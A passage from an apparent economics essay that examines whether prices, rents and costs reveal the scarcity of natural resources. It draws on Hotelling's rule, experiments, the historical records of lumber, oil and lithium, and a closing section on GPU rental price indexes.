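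*Should We Worry About the Failure of the Hotelling Rule?* (2008) examines whether prices still reflect scarcity when the rule fails. The answer depends on the cause of the failure, and different causes can produce the same price record. A flat price correctly indicates that a metal has not become harder to obtain if technology keeps making poorer ore usable. But if owners sell as fast as they can because they fear that a government will seize their mines, the price is too low and hides the scarcity.

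### A test in the laboratory

An experiment can remove most of these complications. In *Tests with Lab Experiments of Hotelling's Rule about Prices of Non-Renewable Resources*, Templeton and Wood (2023) put students, mostly from quantitative subjects, into groups of four sellers. Each seller had four periods to sell a stock of an imaginary resource to a computer. Extraction was free, everyone knew how much was left, and the price in credits was 300 minus the number of units the group sold that period. A virtual bank paid interest on earnings, so selling early had an advantage.

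The model predicts a price of 60 in every period when each seller had 300 units, which was more than they could profitably sell. When each had only 100 units, the resource was scarce, and the model predicts that the price would rise over the four periods, from about 157 to 250 at an interest rate of 25% a period and from about 129 to 293 at 50%.

Average prices behaved much as predicted. They rose when the resource was scarce and mostly stayed flat when it was abundant, and a higher interest rate made them start lower and end higher. Individual sellers and prices in individual markets were much less predictable, perhaps partly because mistakes reduced earnings only slightly. At 50% interest, someone who ignored the theory and sold 25 units in every period would have earned only about 5% less than someone who followed it, so Templeton and Wood deducted a fixed fee from everyone's earnings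 to make the difference proportionally larger.

An earlier experiment by Roel van Veldhuizen and Joep Sonnemans (2018) casts more doubt on whether prices give early warning of scarcity. It had two sellers instead of four, and the resource was scarce in both versions. When sellers had larger stocks, they paid less attention to the future and sold too much too early. If mine owners do the same, the price will be too low while the limit is still distant, which is when a warning would be most useful.

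Neither experiment shows that real markets follow the rule, because real owners don't know the size of the stock or future demand. But Templeton and Wood's results make it less likely that the rule fails in real markets simply because people cannot reason about whether to sell now or later.

### How much of the price is rent

Rent that makes up only a small part of a resource's price will have little effect on that price, even if it grows exactly as Hotelling predicted. In *The elephant in Hotelling's room*, Hart and Spiro (2011) reviewed earlier estimates, calculated rent's share of past and future oil and coal prices, and considered theoretical explanations. They concluded that scarcity rents had historically been marginal or non-existent and almost certainly did not dominate the prices of these fuels in 2011. They advised against using rent as the main basis for policy or for explaining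 prices.

In 2019 Saudi Arabia could produce a barrel of oil for about $5 to $8, and oil sold for around $60. Much of that gap exists because Saudi fields are unusually good and OPEC restricts output, so the gap does not measure the scarcity rent. To find the scarcity rent, an economist would have to compare the price with the cost of the most expensive barrel that producers still find worth extracting, and then remove the effect of OPEC.

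A low rent may also be an accurate signal, for instance if owners rightly expect a substitute to arrive or the stock to last for centuries. But if the rent is low, the price can respond only slightly when that outlook worsens.

Suppose a metal sells for $100, of which $5 is rent, as in the highest estimate for nickel. If surveyors then discover that much less ore remains than anyone thought, and the rent immediately doubles, the price rises to $105. Without such news, the rent would take about 14 years to double at 5% interest. Jacks's short booms typically raised commodity prices by 25% to 75%, so hardly anyone would notice an increase of $5. While rents are this small, a sharp rise in the price of a fuel or metal is much more likely to come from higher production costs, market power or a shortage of wells and mines than from a shrinking stock.

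## Arguments over whether any price can reveal scarcity

When scarcity rent makes up only a few per cent of a price, a growing shortage of ore can have little effect on that price. Some economists make the more basic objection that, even with perfect data, a cost, rent or price can move in the opposite direction to scarcity, or can reflect only the ignorance of the people who set it.

### Where each indicator goes wrong

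Brown and Field (1978), in *Implications of Alternative Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity*, judged unit cost and product price to be deficient measures of scarcity and preferred the rent on the resource. A product's price can fall even as the resource becomes scarcer. Suppose a plank sells for $10, of which $2 pays for the standing tree and $8 for felling and sawing. Better saws then cut the $8 to $5, while trees become scarcer and double in price to $4. The plank now sells for $9.

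Brown and Field required, at minimum, that a good index rise when present or expected demand grows relative to supply. James Smith (2010), in *On The Portents of Peak Oil (And Other Indicators of Resource Scarcity)*, applied this condition to a hypothetical resource somewhat like oil. There are 4,000 units in the ground, each costs $20 to extract, and a substitute costs $100. The interest rate is 10% and demand grows by 1.5% a year. Smith calculated the initial price under Hotelling's rule, then recalculated it after changing one assumption at a time.

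| Change | Extraction cost | Rent | Opening price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $6.61 | $26.61 |
| A quarter of the stock turns out not to exist | $20 | $10.64 | $30.64 |
| Demand drops by a quarter | $20 | $3.76 | $23.76 |
| Extraction cost drops at once to $15 | $15 | $7.42 | $22.42 |
| Extraction cost starts falling by 3% a year | $20 | $7.72 | $27.72 |

Extraction cost is a poor indicator of scarcity because it does not change when a quarter of the stock disappears. Rent can also mislead, since it rises when extraction becomes cheaper even though the resource is then less scarce. This happens because each unit in the ground has a bigger cost advantage over the substitute. Price is a better indicator because it rises when the stock shrinks and falls when demand or extraction cost drops. But it also rises if costs are about to fall gradually, because owners hold the resource back to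 extract it more cheaply later.

Smith counted that last result as a failure of price, which seems harsh. Using a unit today involves a bigger sacrifice if somebody could have extracted it for less in ten years, and Fisher wanted an indicator to summarize that sacrifice. The higher price would mislead only someone who took it as a sign that the resource was running out.

Brown and Field also wanted an index to show what had caused a change, which Smith thought was probably impossible for any good. If the price of wheat and the amount sold both rise, demand must have grown, but supply may have grown or shrunk. To find out which, an analyst must know how strongly buyers and farmers respond to price, and the price record alone doesn't show that.

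Earlier critics had shown that cost, rent and price can diverge while a mine empties exactly as its owners planned. Smith further distinguished expected changes from unexpected ones, because only a departure from the expected path shows that people have become richer or poorer. If owners expected the rent to grow by 5% and it grew by 8%, the extra three percentage points would be the signal. To apply this distinction, economists need to know the expected path, but the tests of Hotelling's rule have not produced one they can rely on.

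### The cost of finding more

Hardly anyone can observe rent, so Brown and Field suggested using marginal discovery cost, the cost of finding one more unit, as a stand-in. A mining company can get another tonne of ore by buying known ore in the ground or by exploring for more. If known ore is worth $10 a tonne and finding more costs $6, companies explore until they have used up the easy prospects and the next tonne costs about $10 to find. Exploration spending appears in company accounts, so it is much easier to measure than rent.

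In *Sustainable Growth and Valuation of Mineral Reserves*, Adelman (1994) went further and denied that a limited, shrinking stock exists. He argued that reserves are an inventory whose value comes from what companies invest in exploring and developing them.

Discovery cost can also be a misleading measure of scarcity. In the exploration model that Ekeland and colleagues solved, every hectare costs the same to explore and is equally likely to hold ore. A discovery therefore costs as much on average when the unexplored ground is almost gone as it did at the start. Suppose that cost is $6 a tonne. While ground is plentiful, the right to explore it might add $1, making ore worth about $7 a tonne. When little ground remains, that right might add $24, making ore worth $30, even though the average discovery cost is still $6.

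Brown and Field conceded that in some important cases there may be no good indicator of scarcity. The American buffalo looks like one of them. Taylor argues in *Buffalo Hunt* that the nineteenth-century slaughter required, among other things, open access to the herds and a price for buffalo products that barely responded to supply. Under open access, a hunter who spared an animal left it for the next hunter, so nobody could earn a rent by waiting. The price of hides gave little sign that the herds were collapsing.

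An accurate price signal does not necessarily save a species. *Markets and biodiversity loss* compares the buffalo with the passenger pigeon and the Atlantic bluefin tuna, and finds that neither very high nor very low prices can ensure that a species survives.

Hall and Hall thought much of the disagreement over indicators arose because economists had different resources in mind. Brown and Field were worried about impending exhaustion, while Barnett and Morse were looking for rising production costs. Hall and Hall recommended using product price where extraction today raises later costs or uses up a fixed stock. Rent might be better in theory for a fixed stock, but price was the only forward-looking measure they could get.

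### Could economists just ask the owners?

All of these measures assume that resource owners know what they are doing. Norgaard (1990), in *Economic Indicators of Resource Scarcity*, argued that this makes the whole exercise circular. His argument runs as follows:

1. Costs, rents and prices result from the decisions of resource owners.
2. If owners know how scarce a resource is, their decisions reflect it. But then anyone who wanted to know could simply ask them.
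3. If owners do not know, prices are as likely to reflect their ignorance as the actual scarcity.
4. Nobody can tell whether owners know without already knowing how scarce the resource is.
5. Therefore prices cannot reveal scarcity to anyone who does not already know about it.

In an earlier version, Norgaard added that under Hotelling's assumptions, asking one owner would be enough. He also noted that much of the remaining fossil fuel and forest in the United States was on public land. Economists who studied the prices of these resources were therefore partly measuring what government agencies knew. But the public had asked about scarcity because it doubted that those agencies and private owners knew enough.

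The obvious reply is that a market combines facts that no single person has, as Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945. If a source of tin fails, the price rises and users economise without needing to know why. Suppose 100 mine owners each know only about their own ore. If every mine turns out to be a third smaller than expected, each owner will want to sell more slowly, and the price will rise before anyone realises that the shortage is general. Asking one owner would reveal little, and asking all 100 might not work either, because owners can exaggerate or keep quiet at no cost, whereas holding back ore costs them today's income.

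This reply defeats the "just ask them" step when knowledge is scattered, but it does not help with facts that nobody has, such as the amount of ore in unexplored ground. Pooling also reduces only independent errors. If 100 equally influential traders estimate the remaining ore, each typically wrong by 50% in an unrelated way, their average will typically be wrong by about 5%. If they all rely on one geological survey that is 50% too high, their average will also be 50% too high. Shared errors of that size do occur, as the US Geological Survey's low estimate of undiscovered oil in 1987 showed.

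Markets also leave out people who cannot trade. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, in V. Kerry Smith's volume, imagined an auction of the Mona Lisa with only two bidders, one of whom hates Renaissance paintings. The other could buy it for a few dollars. Future generations cannot bid for today's oil, so Georgescu-Roegen did not think its price could show its true scarcity. He reports Stiglitz's answer that each owner sells to a later one, so the needs of distant buyers affect today's price through a chain of sales. Georgescu-Roegen replied that people look ahead about thirty years at most. The chain can still work with short horizons, since each owner only has to guess what the next buyer will pay. But every buyer has to guess well, so Norgaard's question about what they know applies here too.

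Norgaard's fourth step is strongest for a single resource whose limit lies far in the future, and weaker for a large group of resources with a long history. For such a group, economists can check how often price rises came before actual shortages, just as people can judge a weather forecaster by old forecasts without knowing tomorrow's weather. Economists would learn more about shortages of mines and factories than about exhaustion, since so few minerals have ever run out.

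Norgaard thought economists could keep using prices and costs but should stop treating them as an alternative to direct evidence about deposits and technology.

### A price that falls while the ore runs out

If Norgaard is right, a market whose participants don't know how scarce a resource is could produce almost any price. Reynolds (1999), in *The mineral economy*, modelled a particularly awkward case, in which cost and price fall for most of a resource's life and then rise sharply near the end. Nobody in the model knows how much of the mineral exists. People learn where to look as they explore, and technology improves. For a long time, these gains lower costs by more than depletion raises them.

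A simpler calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose explorers search more or less at random, so that when half the ore is gone, each tonne takes twice as much searching to find. Better methods make searching 3% cheaper each year. Miners find and sell 1% of the original stock every year, and because nobody knows the size of the stock, nobody charges a scarcity rent. The price therefore equals the cost:

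price = 100 × e^(−0.03t) ÷ share of the ore still in the ground

The last column of the table shows the price if the ore were instead practically unlimited but the cost of searching fell by only 1.5% a year.

| Year | Ore left | Price, limited ore | Price, unlimited ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $100 | $100 |
| 20 | 80% | $69 | $74 |
| 40 | 60% | $50 | $55 |
| 60 | 40% | $41 | $41 |
| 80 | 20% | $45 | $30 |
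| 90 | 10% | $67 | $26 |
| 95 | 5% | $116 | $24 |
| 99 | 1% | $513 | $23 |

The price of the limited ore falls for 67 years. With only a tenth of the ore left, it is still a third below its starting level, and it does not get back to $100 until about year 94. For the first 60 years the two prices stay within 10% of each other, so an economist with 60 years of perfect price data could hardly tell whether the ore was running out or would never run out. Exploration data would show the difference, because when ore is running out, explorers with the same equipment find less and less of it for the same effort.

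The faster technology improves, the later the price starts to rise. If searching became only 1% cheaper each year, the price would rise from the beginning. At 5%, the price would reach its low point in year 80 instead of year 67, and the warning would be shorter.

The result also depends on people not knowing the size of the stock. Someone who knew it could buy ore for $41 in year 67, store it, and sell it for $513 in year 99. If storage were free, that would be a return of about 8% a year. With interest at 5%, many people would do this, and their purchases would push the price up well before the end. The calculation also assumes that buyers take the same amount every year, whatever the price. If they used less as the price rose, the remaining ore would last longer and the price would climb more slowly. A substitute available at $100 would keep the price from rising above that level.

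In the model, a price can fall for most of a century even though the resource has only a few decades left, so it is a mistake to infer abundance from a falling price, as people often do. This doesn't make such a path likely for any actual mineral, because owners usually know something about their deposits and geologists can see discoveries getting smaller.

### The defence of price

Julian Simon, who won the bet over the five metals, made the best-known case for relying on price in *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, a chapter of his book *The Ultimate Resource 2*. He argued that consumers care about the price of the services a material gives them, not how much of it is in the ground. Speculators who expect a shortage buy early and bid up today's price. The current price therefore reflects the best guesses of professionals who study commodities and lose money when they are wrong.

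Simon preferred past prices to physical estimates as a guide to scarcity, just as he would judge a racehorse by its past races rather than by a vet's inspection of its bones. In 1976 the scientist Earl Cook predicted that the price of mercury would keep climbing, because it had recently risen and the supply was finite. The price soon resumed its long decline.

Fisher also preferred price as an indicator, but argued for it more cautiously. He reasoned that the physical stock is unknown and perhaps unknowable, and that price is a "summary statistic" of all the conflicting influences on it. In his model, price rises as the stock shrinks whether or not extraction gets more expensive, but cost and rent do not reliably rise.

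Simon's defence combines two independent claims. One is that today's price reflects what traders know about the future. The other is that a long fall in prices will probably continue unless there is a convincing reason to expect a change. Georgescu-Roegen had already objected to this kind of extrapolation, writing that someone who watched one person up to the age of thirty might well conclude that the person would never develop hardened arteries. An economist who extrapolated from the first 60 years in the table of limited ore would be wrong almost at once.

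Simon answered that technical progress seemed to be speeding up. If the stock is fixed, however, faster progress only postpones the rise in price. Neither Simon nor Adelman accepted that the stock was fixed in any meaningful economic sense. The underlying disagreement is about whether it is fixed, which we cannot settle with a price series.

Price still looks like a better measure of scarcity than a count of reserves, because it responds, if imperfectly, to costs, substitutes and expected discoveries. Econlib calls price the more reliable indicator as long as demand is not falling and neither governments nor cartels distort the market. Simon accepted similar limits and gave OPEC's 1973 price increase as an example. These exceptions are common enough that an analyst has to check for them before treating a price as evidence of scarcity.

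### When a price can warn

A price can reveal a coming shortage only if somebody knows something about the shortage and can profit from acting on it. That knowledge can be scattered among many people. Ownership matters as much as knowledge, since a buffalo hunter who foresaw the end of the herds could gain nothing by waiting when he didn't own the animals.

When a government caps a price or rations a good, the shortage appears in queues and waiting lists, so an analyst should look there rather than at the price. An expected cap can distort the price even before it takes effect. Stiglitz argued that if oil companies expect the government to keep prices low in a future shortage, they have less reason to save oil for it, so they extract too much now, which makes today's price too low as well.

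**Long-dated contracts.** Suppose a refined metal costs $100 today and everyone expects it to cost $200 in ten years. With interest at 5% a year and storage at another 3%, buying the metal now and holding it until then would cost about $216. Traders therefore have no reason to stockpile it, and the spot price stays at $100 despite the expected shortage. A contract for delivery in ten years would trade near $200, leaving aside any payment for risk. Such a contract is useful as a warning only if it runs at least as long as it takes to build new supply.

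How well a price indicates scarcity depends partly on how strongly demand responds to price. If a 10% price increase makes buyers cut their use by about 5%, a 10% shortfall in supply raises the price by about 23%. If the same increase makes them cut their use by only 1%, a 10% shortfall nearly triples the price, and a shortfall of just 2% raises it by 22%. In such a market, the price rise caused by a strike at one mine can look like the start of a serious shortage. Demand can also respond too strongly for the price to reveal scarcity. Buffalo hides were a small part of the world trade in hides, so buyers could turn to cattle hides, and the price barely moved while the herds disappeared.

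## Whether prices rose before past supply shortfalls

The buffalo is only one case, so it does not show how prices usually behave before a shortfall. American lumber, crude oil and lithium each went through large price changes, and enough is known about their output to compare the timing of the two. A shortfall here means that output falls, stalls or lags well behind demand. A price rise counts as a true warning if it comes well before a shortfall, and as a false alarm if no shortfall follows. A rise that coincides with a shortfall confirms it but gives no warning.

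### A century of dearer wood

Wood was a major source of fuel, building material and chemicals in the nineteenth-century United States. Muller (2025), in *Firewood in the American Economy*, collected more than 6,000 price quotes and found that the real price of firewood rose by 0.2% to 0.4% a year between 1700 and 2010. It rose fastest from 1800 to the Civil War, at 0.7% to 1% a year, or about 50% to 80% over 60 years. Cleveland and Stern, in *Productive and exchange scarcity*, tested the price of lumber from 1800 to 1990 and also described forest products as growing more expensive relative to other manufactured goods.

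Output kept growing for most of that time. Production at American sawmills peaked around 1907, after the price had been rising for roughly a century, and was lower for several decades afterward. The economic historians Douglass North, Terry Anderson and Peter Hill, in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), write that wood use per person in 1954 was half its 1900 level. The population slightly more than doubled between those years, so total wood use was about the same in both.

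Of the three histories, lumber is the best example of a true warning, but the warning was vague. Someone who noticed the rise in prices in 1830 could not have known whether the limit was ten years away or eighty. Some of the increase may also have come from the cost of hauling wood farther as farmers cleared the land around towns, which would not mean the country was running out of wood.

North, Anderson and Hill describe grave concern that expensive wood would hold back economic growth. It didn't, because people came to need less of it. Fossil fuels replaced firewood, and by 1900 engineers were building nearly all bridges, ships and machinery from iron or steel. Plywood made use of material that sawmills had thrown away. Trees also grew back on abandoned farmland, and by the middle of the twentieth century American forests were growing faster than loggers cut them. Coal and steel were getting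 better and cheaper anyway, but expensive wood gave buyers another reason to switch. Anyone who asks only whether the economy ran short of wood would consider the warning a false alarm, even though people acted on it.

### Oil in the 1970s

The price of American oil did not rise before a real shortfall in supply. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil output would peak around 1970, and it did. Until the early 1970s, however, government agencies regulated the price and left it unchanged for long periods, as Baumeister and Kilian explain in *Forty Years of Oil Price Fluctuations* (2016). Hubbert's success does not show that geologists' forecasts are generally better than prices. Smith notes that oil output in 1970 was over a third higher than Hubbert had predicted. Hubbert also expected American gas output to peak in 1973 at 14 trillion cubic feet a year, but in 2009 it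 was 21 trillion.

The price of Middle Eastern oil couldn't give much warning either, because agreements signed in Tehran and Tripoli in 1971 effectively fixed what governments there received for each barrel. When the world economy boomed in 1972 and 1973, many producers were already close to capacity. The prices of other industrial raw materials climbed steadily from November 1971, and by February 1974 they had risen about 75% as much as oil. Baumeister and Kilian treat these prices as a guide to oil's shadow price. On that reading, demand pressure appeared in other markets almost two years before it appeared in the price of oil.

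In October 1973, during a war between Israel and a coalition of Arab states, Arab producers cut their output and raised their prices. The price of West Texas Intermediate, the American benchmark, rose from $4.31 a barrel in September to $10.11 in January. *Causes and Consequences of the Oil Shock of 2007–08* (Hamilton, 2009) compares this episode with three later ones. It reports the price changes as logarithms, which the table converts into percentages.

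| Episode | Average loss of world output | Largest rise in price |
|---|---|---|
| October 1973 to March 1974 | 4.0% | 51% |
| November 1978 to July 1979 | 1.3% | 47% |
| October 1980 to March 1981 | 1.2% | 29% |
| August to October 1990 | 2.9% | 105% |

Hamilton concludes that political events caused these shocks, because buyers respond so little to price that small losses of output can explain most of the price increases. Baumeister and Kilian give more weight to demand and attribute at most a quarter of the 1973–74 rise to supply cuts unrelated to economic conditions. On either account, the recorded price of oil jumped when output fell, not before.

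In 1979 the price rose even later. The Iranian revolution left OPEC's January output 8% below its September level, but OPEC had made up the loss by April. Benchmark oil still cost less than $16 a barrel that month, about a dollar more than before the revolution. A year later it cost almost $40. Baumeister and Kilian attribute about two thirds of the increase to a strong world economy and one third to companies stockpiling oil in case of future shortages.

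The stockpilers were partly right. In September 1980, about 16 months after the price began to climb, Iraq invaded Iran and exports from both countries fell. The benchmark oil price then rose only from $36 to $38. Hamilton's figure of 29% is larger, probably because it uses the average cost to American refiners, which price controls had held down.

The high oil prices of 1980 did not indicate lasting scarcity. A recession and more efficient use reduced demand, while Mexico, Norway and the United Kingdom expanded production. OPEC's share of the market fell from 53% in 1973 to 28% in 1985. Saudi Arabia cut its own output to support the price but gave up at the end of 1985, and the price collapsed in 1986.

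### Flat output and the price peak of 2008

The next big increase in the oil price looked much more like a sign of depletion. Oil cost about $20 a barrel at the end of 2001, $55 in 2005 and $145 at its peak on 3 July 2008. Adjusted for inflation, the price tripled between the end of 2001 and the middle of 2007. World output grew by 6% between 2003 and 2005, to 85 million barrels a day, and then hardly changed until 2008. The price started rising about three years before output stalled, although some of that early rise was a recovery from a slump.

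Production was falling in the North Sea and at Cantarell, a giant Mexican field. Saudi Arabia produced 850,000 barrels a day less in 2007 than in 2005. Hamilton could not tell whether this was because the country's largest field was running down or because the government had chosen to produce less. Chinese consumption rose by 870,000 barrels a day over the same two years, so consumers elsewhere had to use less.

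Hamilton estimated how far the price had to rise to make them do so. If oil had stayed at $55, rising incomes would have increased demand to about 90.5 million barrels a day by the first half of 2008, but producers supplied only 85.5 million. The elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price, that would make $142 the price that closes this gap is:

elasticity = (ln 90.5 − ln 85.5) ÷ (ln 142 − ln 55) = 0.06

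If the price elasticity of oil demand was 0.06, a 10% higher price would reduce demand by about 0.6%, and the shortfall would have produced a price of $142. With an elasticity of 0.10, the price would have been $97. Earlier studies support either value. Hamilton thinks traders didn't know which was right either, and that the important news of early 2008 was that even $100 oil would not stop demand from growing.

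Some people blamed speculators instead. If speculators had held the price above the level that balances supply and demand, unsold oil should have piled up. But American refiners held less oil than normal in late 2007 and the first half of 2008, when the price rose fastest. Hamilton accepts that the price went too high in July 2008 and that investors' money contributed, but considers weak responses to price and flat output the main causes.

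The financial crisis ended the surge, and by February 2009 oil cost $39 a barrel. The price soon recovered to around $100, so the recession had not solved the supply problem. American companies then learned to extract oil from shale by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock, which surprised many analysts. According to Baumeister and Kilian, large increases in world output came about five years after the price peak, much as they had after 1973. That delay makes sense if producers elsewhere, like those in Texas, have to drill new wells to raise output. Between June 2014 and January 2015, the price of Brent, the international benchmark, fell from $112 to $47. Baumeister and Kilian attribute $16 of the first $49 of this fall to earlier news about production, including shale.

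Cheap oil had become harder to find, even though the prediction that world output had peaked for good was wrong. Resilience's *The Changing Face of World Oil Markets*, a summary of a 2014 paper by Hamilton, reports that the growth in production since 2005 came from lower-quality hydrocarbons. In *Oil Prices, Exhaustible Resources, and Economic Growth* (2012), Hamilton had written that past growth came mostly from opening up new areas and warned that this era could soon end. Shale was an exception, because its output grew mainly through better technology.

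### What oil futures implied

Futures contracts set a price today for oil delivered later, so their prices could have given an earlier warning. *Uncertainty, Expectations, and Fundamentals*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, reports that in the 1990s the most distant contracts stayed around $20 to $22 a barrel even when the spot price moved sharply. From early 2005 they mostly followed the spot price. *Fundamentals, Trader Activity and Derivative Pricing* (Büyükşahin, Haigh and colleagues, 2008) dates a similar change for one-year and two-year contracts to mid-2004. By the time long-dated contracts had become expensive, spot oil was expensive too, so the contracts added little warning.

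Between 2003 and early 2008, futures contracts for the next six months mostly implied that oil would get cheaper, but it became almost five times as expensive. Resilience's *Oil futures and the future of oil* reasoned that, under Hotelling's theory, oil for later delivery should cost more if traders feared exhaustion. The lower prices for later delivery suggested instead that traders expected more supply or less demand within a year or two.

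A futures price combines a forecast with a payment for taking on risk. When Baumeister and Kilian subtract an estimate of this payment, traders often seem to have expected prices to rise after all. But the estimate comes from a model published in 2014, so nobody could have used it during the boom.

Futures prices also did not predict the 2008 collapse in oil prices. On Hamilton's futures curve for 11 July 2008, contracts for delivery up to 2011 were priced between about $141 and $146 a barrel. By the end of December, oil cost $40.

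Futures prices do contain useful information over shorter periods. Haag, Hottman and Tinkham (2026), in *Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices*, compared forecasts based on futures contracts of up to a year with a forecast of no change in price, for 12 commodities since 2005. When futures were at least 15% below the spot price, the futures forecasts typically had errors about 30% smaller than the no-change forecast. When the gap was between 5% and 15%, in either direction, their errors were only 3% or 4% smaller. For Brent oil, the futures forecasts had the largest errors when futures differed most from the spot price.

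After war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, oil for delivery in December sold for as much as $40 less than oil for May or June, according to CME Group's *Implications of WTI Oil Futures in Backwardation Amid the Supply Crunch* (2026). Traders evidently expected the disruption to be short.

### Lithium and the time it takes to open a mine

The price of lithium, which is used in batteries for electric cars and grid storage, soared and then collapsed in under five years. A tonne of lithium carbonate in China cost around 40,000 yuan in 2020, nearly 600,000 in late 2022 and about 60,000 in the middle of 2025. Inflation was far too small to explain these changes. World mine output rose every year during the boom, and in 2024 it was nearly three times its 2020 level.

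Demand had grown faster than companies could open mines. Suppose demand at the old price grows by 40% in a year but output grows by only 25%, and the elasticity of demand is 0.1. The price has to triple to balance the market. If output then grows by 35% the next year and demand by 20%, the two match again and the price returns almost to where it began. Someone watching only the price could mistake the rise for a sign of depletion, although output never fell and no deposit got worse.

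The price of lithium began to climb in late 2020, and the largest additions to output followed two or three years later. Investors learned early from the rise that new mines would be profitable, but battery makers had hardly any warning of the shortage because it had already begun when the price rose.

A smaller cycle followed in 2026. The price of lithium carbonate rose from 120,000 yuan in January to about 200,000 in mid-May, then fell to 90,000 in November, according to *碳酸锂重挫，三个月跌近50%，发生了什么？* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). Li Pan, an analyst at the data firm Mysteel, attributes the rise to supply trouble in Zimbabwe, stockpiling for export and demand for grid batteries. In *碳酸锂价格触及年内低点 较5月中旬高点已跌去近六成* (2026), a report from the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), Li says the fall began after another firm raised its estimate of existing stocks. Traders then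 became convinced that the future supply gap would narrow, because Australian ore was cheaper, Chinese output was recovering and a very large mine was closer to approval.

Li still expects a shortage in 2027, with demand of 2.82 million tonnes and supply of 2.73 million. The growth rates in the same forecast imply a shortfall of about 4% of demand in 2026 and 3% in 2027. The price more than halved even though the forecast gap shrank by only about one percentage point, so the size of a price change is a poor guide to the size of a shortage. The low price could also contribute to the next shortage. Analysts at Guangfa Futures think 80,000 to 90,000 yuan is close to the full cost of some mines and may discourage new investment.

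### Comparing the price rises

| Price rise | Output | Timing | What ended it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumber, from 1800 | Grew until about 1907 | Price led by about a century | Substitutes and regrowth | True warning, but with no date |
| Oil, 1973–74 | Fell 4% | Together | New fields and lower demand | Came with the shortfall |
| Oil, 1979–80 | Fell, recovered, then fell again | After the first loss, before the second | Recession and new fields | Partly true for the war, false for lasting scarcity |
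| Oil, 2002–08 | Flat from 2005 | Price led by about three years | Recession, then shale | Mostly came with the shortfall, false for a permanent peak |
| Lithium, 2020–22 | Kept growing | Price rose with the shortage | New mines | Came with the shortfall, false for depletion |
| Lithium, 2026 | Kept growing | Price rose with the shortage | Expected supply and weaker demand | Came with the shortfall, false for depletion |

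Flat output can result from either depletion or slow construction. Output was flat and prices were high for both lumber after 1907 and oil after 2005. After about five years, producers had had time to respond and oil output grew strongly again, but lumber output stayed below its peak for decades. Observers in 2008 would have had to wait until about 2013 to tell the two causes apart this way.

Some of these classifications depend on the date chosen for the start of the price rise. If the oil boom began in 2003, when the price was already $28, it preceded the flattening of output by about two years instead of three. The classifications also rely on hindsight, because only later events show whether a price increase was a false alarm.

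A more serious problem is that people remember these episodes because prices moved. Shortfalls that left the price unchanged seldom become famous, and the peak in American oil output appears here only because oil is well known for other reasons. Many price rises that were not followed by a shortage are forgotten too. Suppose ten of 100 resources run short, and the price rises beforehand in eight of those ten but also in 30 of the other 90. A historian who studies only the ten shortages will find that the price rose beforehand 80% of the time. But only eight of the 38 price rises came before a shortage, so someone who sees a price rise should expect a shortage only 21% of the time.

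Nobody can calculate the real percentages from three chosen commodities. The 326 short booms that Jacks counted would be a better starting point, but someone would have to match each one with output records and also look for shortfalls that happened without a boom.

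## GPU rental rates

Barnett and Morse had almost ninety years of figures on American mines, but the main price series for AI computing begin only in 2023. These series track the rent on graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that developers use by the thousand to train and run AI models. The usual benchmark is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. The H200 succeeded it, and the B200 and B300 belong to a newer generation called Blackwell. Customers pay by the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one chip. They rent from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) or from neoclouds (smaller specialists).

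### What the indexes measure

Hourly rental rates for the same chip vary widely. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı found H200s advertised in November 2026 at prices from $2.09 an hour at a small provider to $13.78 at Microsoft. Networking, support and the length of the commitment all affect the rate, so anyone who builds an index has to decide which prices to count.

The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes two measures of GPU rental rates. For its one-year H100 index, it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and reports the middle half of their answers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that most rentals run for at least six months at privately negotiated prices, which never appear on a website. The second measure is an hourly average across the whole market. It gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract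 Composite Index methodology*.

Ornn, a trading platform for computing, counts only completed rentals, which its *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy* calls "real trades." Silicon Data (2025), a market data company, instead started its H100 index with 3.5 million prices from rental platforms, which it adjusts to a standard configuration. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (2026) says Silicon Data's indexes track on-demand prices, the rates for customers who make no long commitment.

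In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate was 29% higher, at $3.53. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) warns against comparing the two directly. The index gives more weight to larger rentals, while the advertised rate is the median of 36 listings, regardless of how many customers each one has. For example, if one provider rents out 900 GPU-hours at $2.60 and nine others rent out a total of 100 at $3.60, the median listing is $3.60 but the average price per hour is $2.70.

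Advertised rates can also understate what renters pay. Sarı's median advertised rate for the H200 was $4.61 in early November, but Ornn's index of completed rentals reached about $7.80 on 11 November. Sellers seldom change their posted prices, and a posted price does not guarantee that a chip is available. Sarı could confirm availability for only 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings, though the status of some others was unknown.

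SemiAnalysis explains that on-demand providers usually keep their rates fixed until their machines are nearly full or too empty. It therefore considers the share of machines in use a better guide to demand than the price. In its own figures, the composite index did not reflect the shortage that developed between October 2025 and March 2026. The index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 while the one-year rent rose by 38% and on-demand H100s sold out.

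Rules that filter out errors can also hide a real price increase. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method, covers 15 providers and leaves out hyperscalers. It excludes any provider whose average price changes by more than 33% at once, until that price is within 30% of the median of the other providers' prices. Suppose all 15 charge $2.50 and 11 of them raise their price to $3.50, one after another. The index would exclude all 11 and stay at $2.50.

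### Rents from 2023 to November 2026

In the first half of 2023, a one-year H100 contract cost about $3.05 an hour, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range. The price fell to $2.00 by the end of 2024 and to $1.70 by October 2025. Providers had plenty of chips and competed to keep them rented before newer ones arrived. Most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips came into use.

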